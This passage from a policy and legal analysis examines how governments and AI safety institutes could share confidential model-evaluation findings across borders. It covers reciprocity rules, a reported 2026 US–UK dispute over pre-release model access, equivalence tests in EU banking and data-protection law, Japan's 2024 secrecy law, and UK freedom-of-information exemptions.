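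Whatever the partner promises, the act does not let the United States share classified material, most of what grand juries hear, or the filings that companies must make before large mergers. The last exclusion is an awkward precedent for AI because it covers information that companies must routinely submit by law. If Congress treated mandatory AI incident reports the same way, foreign governments would not receive some of the information they most want.

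The act also requires the government to publish each proposed agreement at least 45 days before signing it and to invite comments. AI institutes have been less open about their agreements.

### One agreement in 27 years

By April 2022 the act had produced only one agreement, which the US and Australia signed in April 1999. *The Federal Trade Commission's International Antitrust Program* (2022) lists ordinary cooperation agreements with eleven jurisdictions but a mutual assistance agreement only with Australia. In December 2020, the FTC's online list, *International Cooperation Agreements*, showed the Australian agreement with an annex and a separate protocol on how the two American agencies would carry it out.

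One explanation is that most partners lacked matching laws. A foreign authority can promise comparable help only if its own legislature lets it collect evidence for the Americans and hand it over, and many authorities had no such power. Australia had passed mutual assistance laws before 1994. But this explanation does not fit Canada, which still had no agreement with the US even though both countries had had the necessary legislation since 2003, according to PYMNTS's *Antitrust Cooperation Among the United States, Canada, and Mexico*.

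In its 2007 report, the Antitrust Modernization Commission, which Congress set up to review antitrust law, raised a concern about the act's clause on permitted use. On one reading, the clause requires every agreement to allow evidence to be used outside antitrust. Since the terms apply to both sides, a foreign authority might worry that evidence it sent to the United States would be used in a customs or tax case. The commission recommended that Congress clarify that agreements need not allow such uses. An official compilation from 2019 shows that Congress had still not amended the act.

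The agencies also had substitutes, which probably reduced the pressure to sign anything more demanding. They had used ordinary cooperation agreements since 1976, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Experience with International Antitrust Enforcement Cooperation*. These agreements help authorities coordinate investigations but do not override secrecy laws. For criminal cases they had mutual legal assistance treaties, which Canada and the US have used many times, according to PYMNTS. In merger reviews the agencies often ask companies to waive confidentiality, and the companies tend to agree because they want quick approval everywhere.

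Waivers are the closest parallel to the consent that AI institutes now rely on. They work less well when the evidence is damaging, since a company suspected of fixing prices has little reason to let two governments share evidence about it. A developer might likewise let an institute share reassuring test results but refuse to let it share alarming ones, which other governments need most.

In 2020 the two American agencies tried again, signing a framework with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. PYMNTS reported at the time, in *FTC & DOJ Sign Antitrust Cooperation Framework With Australia, Canada, New Zealand*, that the framework was meant to lead to a series of further agreements. The FTC's list of April 2022 includes no such agreements.

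Each promise in the act is reasonable on its own, but together they made a gateway that hardly anyone used. This record does not prove that reciprocity kept partners away, because the other clauses and the substitutes would have had an effect anyway.

### Reciprocity when few countries have leading developers

The United States is in roughly the position of country A in AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American, although Google's AI laboratory has its headquarters in London. If Washington asked for as much confidential information as it shared, none of the other nine members of the international network could supply it. China, which might come closest, is not a member.

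Requiring partners to offer comparable help would sometimes exclude useful ones. If the EU copied the 1994 act, UK AISI might fail to qualify because it lacks the EU AI Office's powers over developers. Yet CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that UK AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models. Two institutes that both depend on developers' goodwill would easily qualify as each other's partners, because neither can promise much help.

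Most countries can therefore reciprocate only in other ways. Kenya's institute, for example, wrote tasks for the network's joint tests. The 2024 partnership between the UK and US institutes provided for "expert talent transfers", according to the AI Security Institute. *Safer together*, an article from the non-profit The Future Society written before the network first met, suggests that institutes should specialize, some in incident response and others in technical tests. Each could then rely on the others' work and compete less for scarce staff.

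The best British example is Inspect, the UK institute's open-source software for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the US. Inspect is a real contribution, but it gives the UK little bargaining power because it is already available to everyone. The US would still have it even if it stopped sharing anything with the UK.

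Testing skill can also lose its value quickly. The UK institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to measure whether models could break into it unaided, and expected to use it for several months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in after 5 hours and 18 minutes, at a cost of about $50, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The result is still a useful warning, but the institute will need a harder test for the next model. A partner that offers tests in exchange for information has to keep making new ones.

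The UK also supplies information. After it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026, the technology secretary said that many other countries wanted to learn from its work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Its memorandum with Australia followed a month later. The UK is like country B when it deals with the United States and more like country A when it deals with Australia. If it required Australia to share as much as it receives, it would be setting a condition that the UK itself could not meet with the United States.

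### The dispute over UK access in autumn 2026

The UK's reliance on American developers seemed to be working well until the summer of 2026. In June a minister told the Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organizations with pre-release access to Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models. But by then the US had issued the export order that cut off foreign users. In August CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the White House was deciding which organizations could use new frontier models. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

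Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and limited it to approved partners, which did not include the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed this in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*. According to the letter, Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the US had access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

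Anthropic's reason remains unconfirmed. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays Financial Times reporting, some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for the exclusion. Anthropic declined to comment on this but had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. At about the same time, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it had not lost access to every American developer's models.

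The second part of the story comes mostly from unnamed sources. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which relayed the report. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story appeared in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House replied immediately.

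As reported, the request put US testers first but did not ban British tests. Even so, if a developer releases a model as soon as the US review ends, the institute loses its chance to find flaws before release. The institute can then use the model as any customer can, but it cannot test the model with the safeguards switched off unless it has special access.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. A Reuters story in The Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, relayed the report but included no immediate comment from President Trump's spokespersons or the companies. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, confirmed on the record that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

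The minister spoke of working with the US "to retain access", while Bloomberg, in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, described a reversal of US policy. The Indian Express reported that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, but this matches the gap between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the true length could be different. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models it tests, as the same minister told Parliament in January (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

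The institute did keep some access. It tested OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards disabled for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which it published on 1 December. OpenAI said the institute had used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. It is not publicly known whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

The reported American reasons in the dispute were the companies' nationality and a wish to secure US systems before sharing the models. None of these reports mentions a complaint that the UK gave too little, so on the public evidence the dispute was not about reciprocity. A partner that met every reciprocity condition might well have been treated the same way.

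But the dispute does show that giving something valuable in return offers little protection to a country that depends on another's developers. The UK had a partnership with the American institute, CAISI, but the reported request came from the White House, which CAISI cannot overrule. The UK had no British frontier model to withhold. It could have stopped sharing its test findings, but British companies and hospitals use the same models, so this would have made its own users less safe. *Safer together* had warned of this kind of dependence in 2024, noting that political shifts or diplomatic tensions could lead institutes to stop collaborating.

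It is also unclear what persuaded Washington. The Telegraph credited the minister's lobbying, while the minister credited a recent summit with King Charles. Neither account mentions a concession. When reporters asked how long the access would last, the minister replied that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Whether to insist on a return

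Supporters argue that reciprocity keeps cooperation going. Suppose a report is worth 1 unit to the recipient, while the sender loses 0.25 through staff time, leak risk and strained relations with the developer. Two equal partners that each send one report a year both gain 0.75 a year. A partner that stops sending gains an extra 0.25 that year but loses 0.75 in every later year, because the other side stops too. If p is the chance that the exchange will survive into the next year, continuing is worth 0.75/(1 − p) and stopping is worth 1, so stopping is better only when p is below 25%.

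The same calculation makes exchanging reports harder to justify when the partners are unequal. Country A gives up 20 × 0.25 = 5 units a year by sending reports to B and gets back a report worth 1. That is a net loss of 4 units a year, so if A cares only about the report it receives, it should stop sending its own. Supporters can reply that B should therefore return more than reports, and B's two engineers might well be worth 4 units to A.

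Critics also answer that A may benefit from B's safety. Attackers who take over B's systems can use them against A, and the two countries' banks and suppliers are connected. If each report to B also saves A 0.2 units by reducing these risks, A breaks even without receiving anything more from B. All these figures are invented, but they show that the disagreement depends on how much of the risk crosses borders, because a sender needs less in return when more of it does.

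The other main argument for reciprocity is that it deters free riding. Testing advanced models is expensive, and the UK institute is the best-funded government body of its kind. If other governments can read its results for free, their finance ministries may see no reason to pay for testers at home. Fewer institutes would then look for flaws, and all the governments would depend on the same few teams.

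This argument is strongest against rich countries that could afford an institute but choose not to have one, and much weaker against poor countries. Even if Kenya spent far more on testing, American developers could still refuse to give it their unreleased models. Supporters can answer this by asking each country for contributions it can make, such as test questions in its own languages. US consumer-protection law is similarly more flexible than the 1994 act, because it makes reciprocity one factor for officials to consider.

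The most serious objection to requiring reciprocity is that countries with little to trade would not receive warnings. Those countries often have few security staff, so they may need the warnings more than anyone. If a model can break into hospital software, patients are at risk whether or not their government has information to trade. Withholding the warning would also be unlikely to persuade that government to build an AI safety institute, since it would not know what it had missed.

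Supporters can answer by exempting urgent warnings and asking for something in return only for detailed reports, research and model access. This seems right, but warnings are hard to separate from detailed reports. A hospital may need technical details to defend itself, and those may be the details the sender wants to trade. Officials who are used to bargaining over information may also be slow to recognize when a finding should be shared unconditionally.

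Critics also fear retaliation. If one side withholds a model and the other withholds its findings in response, both end up with less information, and neither may want to give way first. Supporters reply that the possibility of retaliation keeps partners honest. The autumn dispute slightly supports the critics, because the UK announced no retaliation and still kept at least some of its access. But the UK had few ways to retaliate, so its restraint may be weak evidence of what two equal partners would do.

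## What counts as comparable legislation

Countries often require comparable legislation, either on secrecy or on the regulation of AI developers, before they share confidential information with a partner. Even a partner that shares plenty of information in return may have laws that expose what it receives.

### Protecting secrets and regulating developers

Comparable secrecy laws protect material after another country receives it. Suppose the UK institute sends details of a jailbreak to a country whose public-records law has no exception for documents from foreign governments. Even if the receiving institute's staff were careful and a memorandum required secrecy, a journalist could use that law to obtain the details and publish them.

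Comparable regulation has other uses, though it would not stop the journalist either. A country that makes developers report stolen model weights will have reports of thefts to send back. Its regulator can also act on what it receives, for example by ordering a developer to fix a flaw. If two countries define a serious incident the same way, their officials can combine reports without first checking whether they are counting the same thing.

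A country can easily meet the demand for secrecy but not the demand for regulation, or the reverse. The UK could plausibly meet the secrecy demand because it has official secrecy laws and a well-developed law of confidence, but it would fail on regulation because it has no statute that regulates frontier developers. A country that copied the EU's AI Act word for word would meet the regulation demand, but it could still fail on secrecy if an older public-records law overrode the copied confidentiality article.

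Under EU banking law, cooperation with foreign authorities can depend on whether both their regulatory regimes and their secrecy rules are equivalent to the EU's. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that coordinates national bank supervisors, must cooperate with foreign authorities "whose regulatory and supervisory regimes have been recognised as equivalent". The EBA's *Guidelines on the equivalence of confidentiality and professional secrecy regimes* (2022) cite this duty and a separate precondition for cooperation arrangements that requires the foreign authority to have equivalent secrecy rules.

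For most exchanges of AI safety information, requiring the recipient to keep the information secret seems better than requiring its country to have comparable regulation. A hospital can act on a warning about a model whether or not its country regulates the developer. Requiring comparable regulation would also exclude the UK and US institutes, which have tested more frontier models than most regulators have. It could make developers less willing to cooperate, since a recipient with the power to fine them might use a report as evidence. The requirement makes more sense when the sender wants the recipient to act against a developer.

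### From "adequate" to identical

Legislators and courts use a few set phrases for how closely another country's rules must match their own. Article 55 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, which covers cooperation agreements between bank supervisors, requires professional secrecy rules "at least equivalent" to the EU's. In *Schrems* (2015), a case about personal data, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, required protection "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU.

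| Wording | Source | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| "an adequate level of confidentiality" | AI Act, Article 78(5) | Undefined; in ordinary language, protection good enough for the material |
| "at least equivalent" | Capital Requirements Directive, Article 55 | Secrecy duties no weaker than the EU's own |
| "essentially equivalent" | *Schrems*, interpreting "adequate" in the 1995 Data Protection Directive | Protection that matches the EU's in practice, though the means may differ |
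| "identical" | Rejected in *Schrems* | The same level of protection |

The table lists the standards from loosest to strictest as EU institutions apply them. "Essentially equivalent" is stricter in practice than "at least equivalent", though it sounds looser because "essentially" leaves room for small shortfalls. The CJEU applied "essentially equivalent" to a country's whole legal order, including its intelligence agencies, while bank supervisors apply "at least equivalent" to the secrecy rules of a single foreign authority. A country can therefore meet the bank supervisors' standard but fail the CJEU's.

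In *Schrems*, the CJEU interpreted "adequate" as "essentially equivalent" because companies could otherwise escape EU rules by processing data abroad. It accepted that the word could not mean identical. Requiring identical laws would be unworkable for a country with several partners, since it could not copy all of their conflicting secrecy laws.

It is unclear whether "adequate" has this demanding meaning in the AI Act. EU legislators adopted the Act nine years after *Schrems*, knowing how the court had read the word. But the court relied on individuals' fundamental rights to privacy and data protection, which also led it to review the Commission's decision strictly. The data law required the foreign country itself to ensure protection, whereas the AI Act requires a confidentiality arrangement. The looser reading seems more likely, though a developer trying to block a transfer would argue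 for the stricter one.

### The EU's test for bank supervisors

Large banks operate in many countries, so their supervisors meet in groups called colleges and exchange confidential information about the banks. Under Article 55, EU authorities may agree to such exchanges with a foreign supervisor only if it guarantees "professional secrecy requirements at least equivalent to" those in the directive. The recipient must need the information for its supervisory tasks. If the information came from another EU country, that country must expressly agree to disclose it. EU securities law uses the same "at least equivalent" phrase in its article on *Exchange of information with third countries*.

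The EBA has turned this phrase into a test that assessors can apply to a foreign statute. The EBA's *CRD Equivalence* sets out four principles:

1. National law must make clear what information is confidential. The EBA's own description covers non-public information that someone receives while working for the supervisor, unless it is so aggregated that nobody can identify an individual bank.
2. A duty of secrecy must bind everyone who works or has worked for the supervisor, including outside auditors and experts, and it must continue after they leave. A duty in a contract is enough if the law punishes its breach.
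3. The supervisor may use the information only for listed purposes, such as checking that a bank meets its obligations or imposing penalties.
4. The supervisor may disclose the information only in clearly defined circumstances. Passing on material from another country generally requires the express consent of the authority that supplied it.

Assessors also look at offences and penalties for leaks, and at evidence of past enforcement. They write a "broad assessment" under each heading and then an overall one, without a points system.

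A finding of equivalence applies to one authority rather than to a whole country. The EBA lists Hong Kong's monetary authority and its securities regulator separately. In 2020 it added New York's state banking supervisor, as the law firm De Brauw (2020) reported. An AI version could assess an institute by its own rules, so a country with generally weak secrecy laws could make its institute eligible by giving it a strong statute.

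A finding of equivalence does not oblige anyone to share information. The EBA leaves the authorities concerned to decide whether they need an arrangement, and a foreign supervisor can join a supervisory college only if all the EU authorities involved consider its secrecy rules equivalent.

The process can be slow even for a familiar partner. The UK's two main financial supervisors joined the list only in December 2025, through the EBA's *Guidelines amending Guidelines on equivalence of confidentiality regimes* (2025), almost five years after the UK left the single market. The same update added Peru's supervisor and confirmed the equivalence of China's National Financial Regulatory Administration. (The update is inconsistent about China: its introduction mentions equivalence under four EU laws, but its detailed table covers only two.)

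The Chinese finding shows a gap in the test, whose criteria concentrate on the supervisor and the purposes of disclosure and do not deal specifically with access by intelligence services. Assessors can take such access into account, and the table cites an intelligence decree for Peru. For China, it cites banking, civil service and court procedure laws, but not the 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires organizations and citizens to support intelligence work. This gap may be tolerable for a bank's capital figures, but it matters more for a jailbreak or a description of how a developer guards its model weights, because an intelligence service could use either in an attack.

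### The *Schrems* cases

EU data protection law has a test that covers intelligence agencies. If the European Commission decides that a foreign country protects personal data adequately, companies may send data there without further safeguards. In 2000 the Commission approved Safe Harbour, a scheme in which US companies certified that they followed a set of privacy principles.

Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained to Ireland's data protection authority about Facebook's transfers of his data to the United States. He relied on Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. The authority rejected the complaint, partly because the Commission had already found US data protection adequate. An Irish court then referred the case to the CJEU, which declared the Commission's decision invalid in October 2015.

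The court relied mainly on the fact that Safe Harbour bound the companies that joined it but not US public authorities. Companies had to disregard its principles when they conflicted with US national security law. The Commission had made no findings about limits on US authorities' access to personal data or about effective remedies for Europeans. FTC procedures dealt with commercial disputes and could not be used against the state.

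The court invalidated the Commission's approval of the United States because the Commission had not found that the country actually ensured adequate protection. The court did not need to decide whether American law was inadequate. It also required the Commission to examine practice as well as written rules, and to check periodically whether its finding was still justified.

In 2016 the Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, which included an ombudsperson to handle Europeans' complaints about surveillance. The court struck this down too in 2020, because American surveillance was not limited to what was strictly necessary and the ombudsperson could not bind the intelligence agencies. But it upheld the standard contract terms that companies use for transfers, according to the CJEU's *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250* (2020). Companies that rely on these terms must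 check that the recipient's local law allows it to comply with them. A memorandum between AI institutes has the same limitation, because it binds at most the institutes and leaves other agencies free to use their powers.

The third scheme, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, dates from 2023. An executive order by President Biden limited surveillance and created a Data Protection Review Court inside the executive branch. The EU's lower court upheld the framework on 3 September 2025 (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025). Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, appealed the following month. His appeal was still pending in November 2026 (Duball, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, 2026).

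On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can remove FTC commissioners without cause. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the framework, and EU law requires independent oversight of data protection. Schrems's organization, noyb, counted 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision and called for the Commission to withdraw its approval (*US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, 2026). Talus, the chair of the EU's data protection board, wrote to the Commission about the ruling a month later and asked for a review (*US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, 2026).

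Officials on both sides played this down. Duball reported that the Commission's representative told a conference the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework rather than government access. This is a fair distinction, but the safeguards against government access depend on an executive order instead of legislation, as Scott (2026) points out in *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying*, so a president could revoke them. In January 2025, the White House also forced out the Democratic members of the board that oversees surveillance, according to Biometric Update's *Trump's firing of FTC members puts US-EU data transfers at risks*.

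Outsiders cannot always read the law they are supposed to assess. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American officials compel technology companies to help collect foreigners' communications. A renewal in March 2026 extended this power until March 2027, and Congress was still considering the law's future in late November. At that point, a court ruling on the programme was 72 days overdue for release and a privacy group had sued to obtain it (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*).

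The data rules apply directly to some AI safety material. An incident report may include users' names or private conversations with a model, and the AI Office would need a lawful basis for sending these abroad. The Data Privacy Framework would not cover a transfer to CAISI, because it applies only to American organizations that have certified their compliance. The AI Office could remove the personal data or agree on specific safeguards with CAISI.

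For everything else, a sender can choose between the narrow banking test and the broad data protection test. The choice matters because the EBA's list includes the US Securities and Exchange Commission, while the CJEU has twice struck down findings that the United States protects personal data adequately. The narrow test is probably enough for information that would mainly interest a competitor. If the information could help an attacker, the sender needs to know what the partner's security agencies can obtain.

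Applying the broad test to everything would exclude too many partners. Nearly every government has agencies that can demand information. Some of these are in the EU, where national security remains largely the responsibility of each member state. Critics of *Schrems* complain that the court held the United States to a standard that some European security services might not meet. Similarly, a sender that demanded complete protection from a partner's security agencies would be asking for something its own country probably could not offer.

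### A checklist for secrecy law

The EBA's principles cover much of what an AI institute would need to check. They have no separate entries for public-records requests or for remedies available to the company concerned, and they hardly deal with security agencies. A fuller checklist could look like this:

| Point | What the receiving country's law should provide |
|---|---|
| What it protects | Non-public material from developers and foreign partners, and the results of the body's own tests |
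| Who it binds | Current and former staff, contractors, outside experts and people on loan from elsewhere |
| Permitted use | Only the safety purposes for which the sender supplied the material |
| Public-records requests | An exemption that clearly covers material from foreign bodies |
| Compelled disclosure | Narrow grounds, notice to the sender, closed hearings and limits on security agencies' access |
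| Onward disclosure | No transfer to others without the sender's express consent |
| Penalties | Punishment for leaks, and a willingness to use it |
| Developer's remedies | Notice of a threatened disclosure, and access to a court that can stop it or award damages |

A definition borrowed from banking would be too narrow because it covers only information that officials receive, and an AI institute produces some of its most sensitive material itself. Aggregate results also hide less in AI because fewer firms are tested. Reporting that "three of 4,000 banks failed the test" identifies none of them, but "one of the four developers tested failed" makes the developer easy to guess. The law should also specify when secrecy ends, since a description of a flaw may become harmless after the developer fixes it.

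The duty of secrecy has to continue after staff and contractors leave, because skilled evaluators are scarce and move between governments, universities and AI companies. An evaluator who knows one developer's weaknesses may work for its rival a year later.

Limits on use address harm that doesn't involve a leak. A law that only punishes disclosure would allow a recipient to keep a report secret but use it to help a domestic AI company, fine the developer or break into another country's systems.

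Some exemptions from public-records laws cover a whole class of documents, while others require officials to weigh the likely harm of release against the public interest in each case. Under the second kind, the sender cannot know in advance whether its report will be released. Requiring officials to consult the sender first reduces this uncertainty while still allowing release.

No country can promise that its courts will never order disclosure. The EBA accepts this, since its restrictions on disclosure exempt cases under criminal law. An AI institute could reasonably ask for notice of a request, time to object and a closed hearing. Even notice may be impossible if a security agency makes the demand, because the law may forbid the recipient to reveal it.

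The effect of a statute's penalties is hard to judge from its text. A new institute will have no record of punishing leaks, which may mean none has occurred or nobody has looked. Damages are of limited use to the developer once a jailbreak is public. A court order that prevents disclosure is more useful, but only if the developer learns of the threat in time and the court accepts claims from foreign companies.

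Strong legal protection on one point cannot make up for a gap on another, so scoring each point and taking an average would be a mistake. For example, long prison sentences for leaks do not stop a court from lawfully publishing a report. But a gap need not rule out all sharing. A country with a broad public-records law could still receive test methods that the sender plans to publish next month.

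An institute can close some gaps itself, using contracts and internal rules to bind its staff, limit how information is used and prevent voluntary onward disclosure. But it cannot create a crime or override a public-records law, so a country that lacks criminal penalties or a public-records exemption usually has to legislate. The US antitrust act discussed above reflects this difference by requiring agreements to cite the partner's confidentiality laws as well as its promises.

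### Japan's 2024 law

Japan legislated partly for this reason. It already had a 2013 law on specially designated secrets, but that law covered defence, diplomacy, counter-espionage and counter-terrorism, and almost everyone cleared under it was an official. Japan had no comparable national system for sensitive economic and technical information. Japanese companies reported missing foreign government projects and meetings because their staff lacked clearances that other countries would recognize.

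Japan's parliament passed the Act on the Protection and Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information in May 2024, and it came into force a year later. It lets ministries designate non-public information about critical infrastructure and supply chains if a leak could harm national security. Only people who have passed a background check may handle this information. With the person's consent, the government examines matters such as their criminal record, drug use, finances, any links to espionage and the nationality of close relatives. Leaking the information can bring up to five years in prison.

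The law covers several items on the checklist by defining what is secret, extending clearances to private companies and punishing leaks. It also allows ministries to give designated information to a foreign government only if that government takes equivalent protective measures.

The law's usefulness for AI safety depends on what the information is about. A finding that a model can shut down a power grid could qualify for designation because it concerns critical infrastructure. A developer's ordinary trade secrets probably could not, so Japan's AI safety institute would need other rules for them. The institute's engineers would need clearances to read a designated report.

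People outside government cannot easily tell whether the law has worked as intended, because allies do not publish what they send and may have had other reasons to share more with Japan, such as concern about China. The law removed one reason for allies to refuse but did not oblige them to share.

### Whether strict secrecy favours closed governments

The more weight a sender gives to secrecy, the more favorably it will rate closed governments. In a democracy, a report can become public through the free press, public-records laws, open courts or a legislature that can demand documents. An authoritarian government can score well on many secrecy criteria because few people can force it to disclose anything. The EBA's finding on China is consistent with this worry, though it concerns one banking regulator and not the Chinese state in general.

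Strict standards could also weaken scrutiny in countries that want to qualify. A government might exempt its AI institute from public-records law to satisfy a partner, and officials might welcome the standard because it also spares them embarrassment. Citizens would then find it harder to learn that the institute had ignored a warning about a model.

The checklist covers more than publication. It also includes limits on security agencies and on use for industrial advantage, which are hard for an authoritarian government to meet credibly. Another item, a developer's right to go to court, gives little protection unless the judges are independent. A sender that takes these requirements seriously would often prefer an open country with a few well-defined routes to disclosure over a closed one where the ruling party can obtain any document.

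Confidential information can also be shared with some people without being made public. Gauci's *Secrecy Without Oversight* draws a useful distinction between publishing trade secrets and showing them to an authority that must keep them confidential. Gauci argues that Article 78 of the AI Act gives companies too much room to resist even confidential disclosure. The proposed remedies include secure facilities where experts can examine a system, and a 30-day limit for companies to justify their claims of confidentiality. The essay relies mostly on cases from other fields, so it does not show that companies have blocked AI regulators in this way.

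The same arrangement could work for material from abroad. A parliamentary committee could read it in closed session, and an independent commissioner could check whether officials had withheld more than necessary. The institute could publish how many warnings it received and how quickly it acted on them. Japan's law has some similar features. Each designation expires after at most five years unless the government renews it, and the Diet amended the bill to require the government to report to it every year.

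Oversight behind closed doors has weaknesses. The overdue surveillance ruling in the United States shows that officials can be slow to release what they are supposed to publish. The removals from the surveillance board show that a president can weaken an oversight body without changing the secrecy law. Committee members may also be unable to explain to voters why they are alarmed. Some loss of public scrutiny therefore seems unavoidable, and it is easier to justify when the secret is an unpatched flaw than when it is a report on whether a government responded to the flaw.

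A sender can limit the loss by narrowing its conditions. It can mark which parts of a report are sensitive and give a date after which the recipient may publish the rest. It can also accept a public-records law that requires a balancing test, if the recipient consults the sender first and an independent body can review the decision.

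## How protection differs between the main jurisdictions

Suppose Kenya's institute finds that prompts in Swahili get past the safeguards of a popular model, which then helps attack mobile-payment systems. Its report contains the prompts, the test results and a description of the safeguards that the developer supplied in confidence. The institute marks the report confidential and sends it to its partners in the UK, the US, the EU, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. In each place, a journalist hears about it and asks for a copy.

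None of the eight jurisdictions can promise Kenya that the report will stay secret. The journalist's chances of getting it depend mainly on whether the local public-records law automatically protects information that foreign governments share in confidence, or requires officials to show that disclosure would cause harm or to weigh secrecy against the public interest.

### United Kingdom

The journalist's request goes to the Cabinet Office, because the government moved UK AISI there in July 2026 when it broke up the science department, according to *Machinery of Government changes*. The Cabinet Office normally has 20 working days to reply. The breakup also means that the EU can no longer make a confidentiality arrangement with the science department.

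The best-fitting exemption is section 27(2) of the *Freedom of Information Act 2000*, which covers confidential information from another state. Information counts as confidential while the terms of its supply require secrecy or the supplier can reasonably expect it. Officials can withhold the report without showing that release would cause harm, but only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in release.

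The journalist would have a reasonable argument for release. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the act, says in its guidance, *Section 27*, that one reason to release information is that it affects public health and safety. But publishing the prompts before the developer fixes the flaw would help attackers, and Kenya might stop sharing. The case for secrecy would probably win at first and weaken after the fix.

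Other exemptions could cover parts of the report. Some exemptions in the *Freedom of Information Act 2000* are absolute, which means the act does not require officials to weigh the public interest.

| Section | What it covers | Absolute? | Use for Kenya's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | Information from or about named security bodies | Yes | Only if the report came through one of them |
| 24 | Information that must stay secret to safeguard national security | No | The prompts, while they still work |
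| 27(2) | Confidential information from another state | No | The whole report |
| 41 | Information whose release would be an actionable breach of confidence | Yes | The developer's description, and probably the rest |
| 43 | Trade secrets, or information whose release would harm commercial interests | No | The developer's description |
| 44 | Information that another law forbids officials to release | Yes | Probably nothing |

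The public interest still counts under section 41, even though the exemption looks absolute. The ICO's *List of exemptions* explains that a breach of confidence may not be actionable if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. But the starting point favours secrecy, so section 41, if it applies, gives Kenya better protection than section 27(2).

Regulators often rely on section 44 because their statutes forbid them to release what they collect, but UK AISI has no such statute.

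Section 23 names GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, so a report that reaches the institute through GCHQ gets absolute protection, which the same report usually would not get if sent directly. This gives governments another reason to use intelligence channels for AI material, as the UK and Canada plan to do.

The ICO's decisions suggest that officials can usually defend a refusal to disclose information. In *Foreign and Commonwealth Office* (2017), the Commissioner let the department withhold part of its correspondence with the US State Department under sections 23 and 27(2). In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the Home Office could use section 41 and the exemption for policy-making to withhold an evaluation of AI tools for processing asylum applications.

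But officials may have to release part of a document. The science department first used section 24 to withhold a whole report, then disclosed a redacted version during the Commissioner's investigation (ICO, 2025). The Commissioner upheld the redactions. Kenya should therefore expect the Cabinet Office to review its report line by line, and perhaps to publish the general findings without the prompts.

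Courts have their own powers to order disclosure. In 2010 the Court of Appeal made the foreign secretary publish seven paragraphs summarizing what American agencies had told the British about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. The government had objected that publication would breach originator control, but an American judge had already published similar findings, which helped Mohamed's case. Parliament then passed the Justice and Security Act 2013, which stops courts from ordering the release of sensitive information in this type of case. The Act protects material from the intelligence services automatically, but it would protect Kenya's report only if a minister certified that disclosure would harm national security or international relations.

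Parliament mostly asks for information and negotiates over it. For example, the institute's director explained the lack of access to Mythos 5.1 in a letter to a committee chair. Ministers can decline to answer, as the AI minister did in January, citing "commercial and security sensitivities", according to Westminster Brief. A select committee has little power to make a department hand over papers, but the whole House can demand them. In December 2018 it held ministers in contempt for withholding legal advice on Brexit, and they published the advice the next day.

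Leaking another country's confidential report would probably be a crime in the UK. Section 3 of the *Official Secrets Act 1989* applies to civil servants and government contractors who make a damaging disclosure of confidential material from another state. A document's confidentiality may be enough to show that its release was likely to cause damage. The maximum sentence is two years, and a journalist who knowingly publishes damaging material from a leak can also commit an offence. Prosecutions need the Attorney General's consent and are rare. *The Official Secrets Acts and Official Secrecy*, an older House of Commons Library briefing, put them at fewer than one a year.

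Section 3 covers documents from states and international organizations but not from companies. The criminal law therefore protects the developer's description of its safeguards more strongly when it arrives in Kenya's report than when the developer sends it to London directly.

### United States

In the US, the request goes to NIST, the agency that contains CAISI. The federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) has nine exemptions, three of which might cover the report.

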